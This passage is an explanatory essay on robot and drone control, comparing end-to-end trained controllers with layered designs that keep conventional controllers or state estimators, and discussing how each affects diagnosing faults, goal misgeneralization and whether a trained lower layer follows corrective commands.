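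Removing the inner loops helps because a conventional inner loop becomes unpredictable when the motors are near their limits, as they often are in a racing drone. The single network can also take a motor from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds.

But if such a drone flies too low, engineers have no tilt command or height setpoint to check. The drone has no separate planner or altitude loop, so they cannot say whether a planner chose the wrong height or an altitude loop failed to hold the right one. It is then unclear which part to call low-level when asking whether that part is misaligned. Engineers can recover some of the distinction through experiments, as Chen and colleagues did by swapping and shifting objects, but this takes more work than reading a log.

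Bahnam and colleagues kept state estimation in a Kalman filter separate from the trained controller, which helped them find and fix a fault. Hard turns pushed the accelerometer past its limit, as Schiaparelli's parachute had done to the lander's rotation sensor, so the estimate went wrong and the drone crashed. The team traced the fault to the accelerometer by comparing the filter's estimates with the camera images. They then had the filter use predictions from a model of the drone whenever the sensor was saturated. The drone had crashed in two of four flights without this change, and it completed all three flights with it. They also suggest training vision and control together in future, partly because the present control network doesn't account for errors in the state estimate. Joint training might make the network better at handling uncertainty, but it could also remove the estimate that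 helped them find the fault.

Other developers keep a conventional controller underneath the trained one. In *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025), a trained policy decides how a drone should move and a hand-written attitude controller carries out its commands. This layering can add delay. A version of the attitude controller that tracked only the desired orientation lagged by about 200 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 15 meters per second travels 3 meters. Also giving the controller a desired rotation rate made the lag negligible.

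A conventional lower layer does not prevent goal misgeneralization. If the legged robot's policy has learned to keep the body parallel to the floor, the robot will lean on a slope even if its joint controllers hold every commanded angle exactly. But engineers can test those controllers separately and see from the commanded angles that the lean came from the policy. They can also limit the commands or switch to a simple backup.

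These benefits depend on the lower layer following its commands, which a trained lower layer may not do. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) examined robots in which one model monitors the task and sends corrections in words to a second model that moves the arm. It found that current models do not reliably follow instructions about how to do a task, such as where to grasp an object or which path to take. Ignoring an instruction to grip gently could lead to what Sinha and colleagues call action misalignment. A hand-written attitude loop follows a tilt command even when the command is wrong, so engineers can correct the drone by correcting the command. If the lower layer is trained, they may have to retrain it before corrections from above have any effect.
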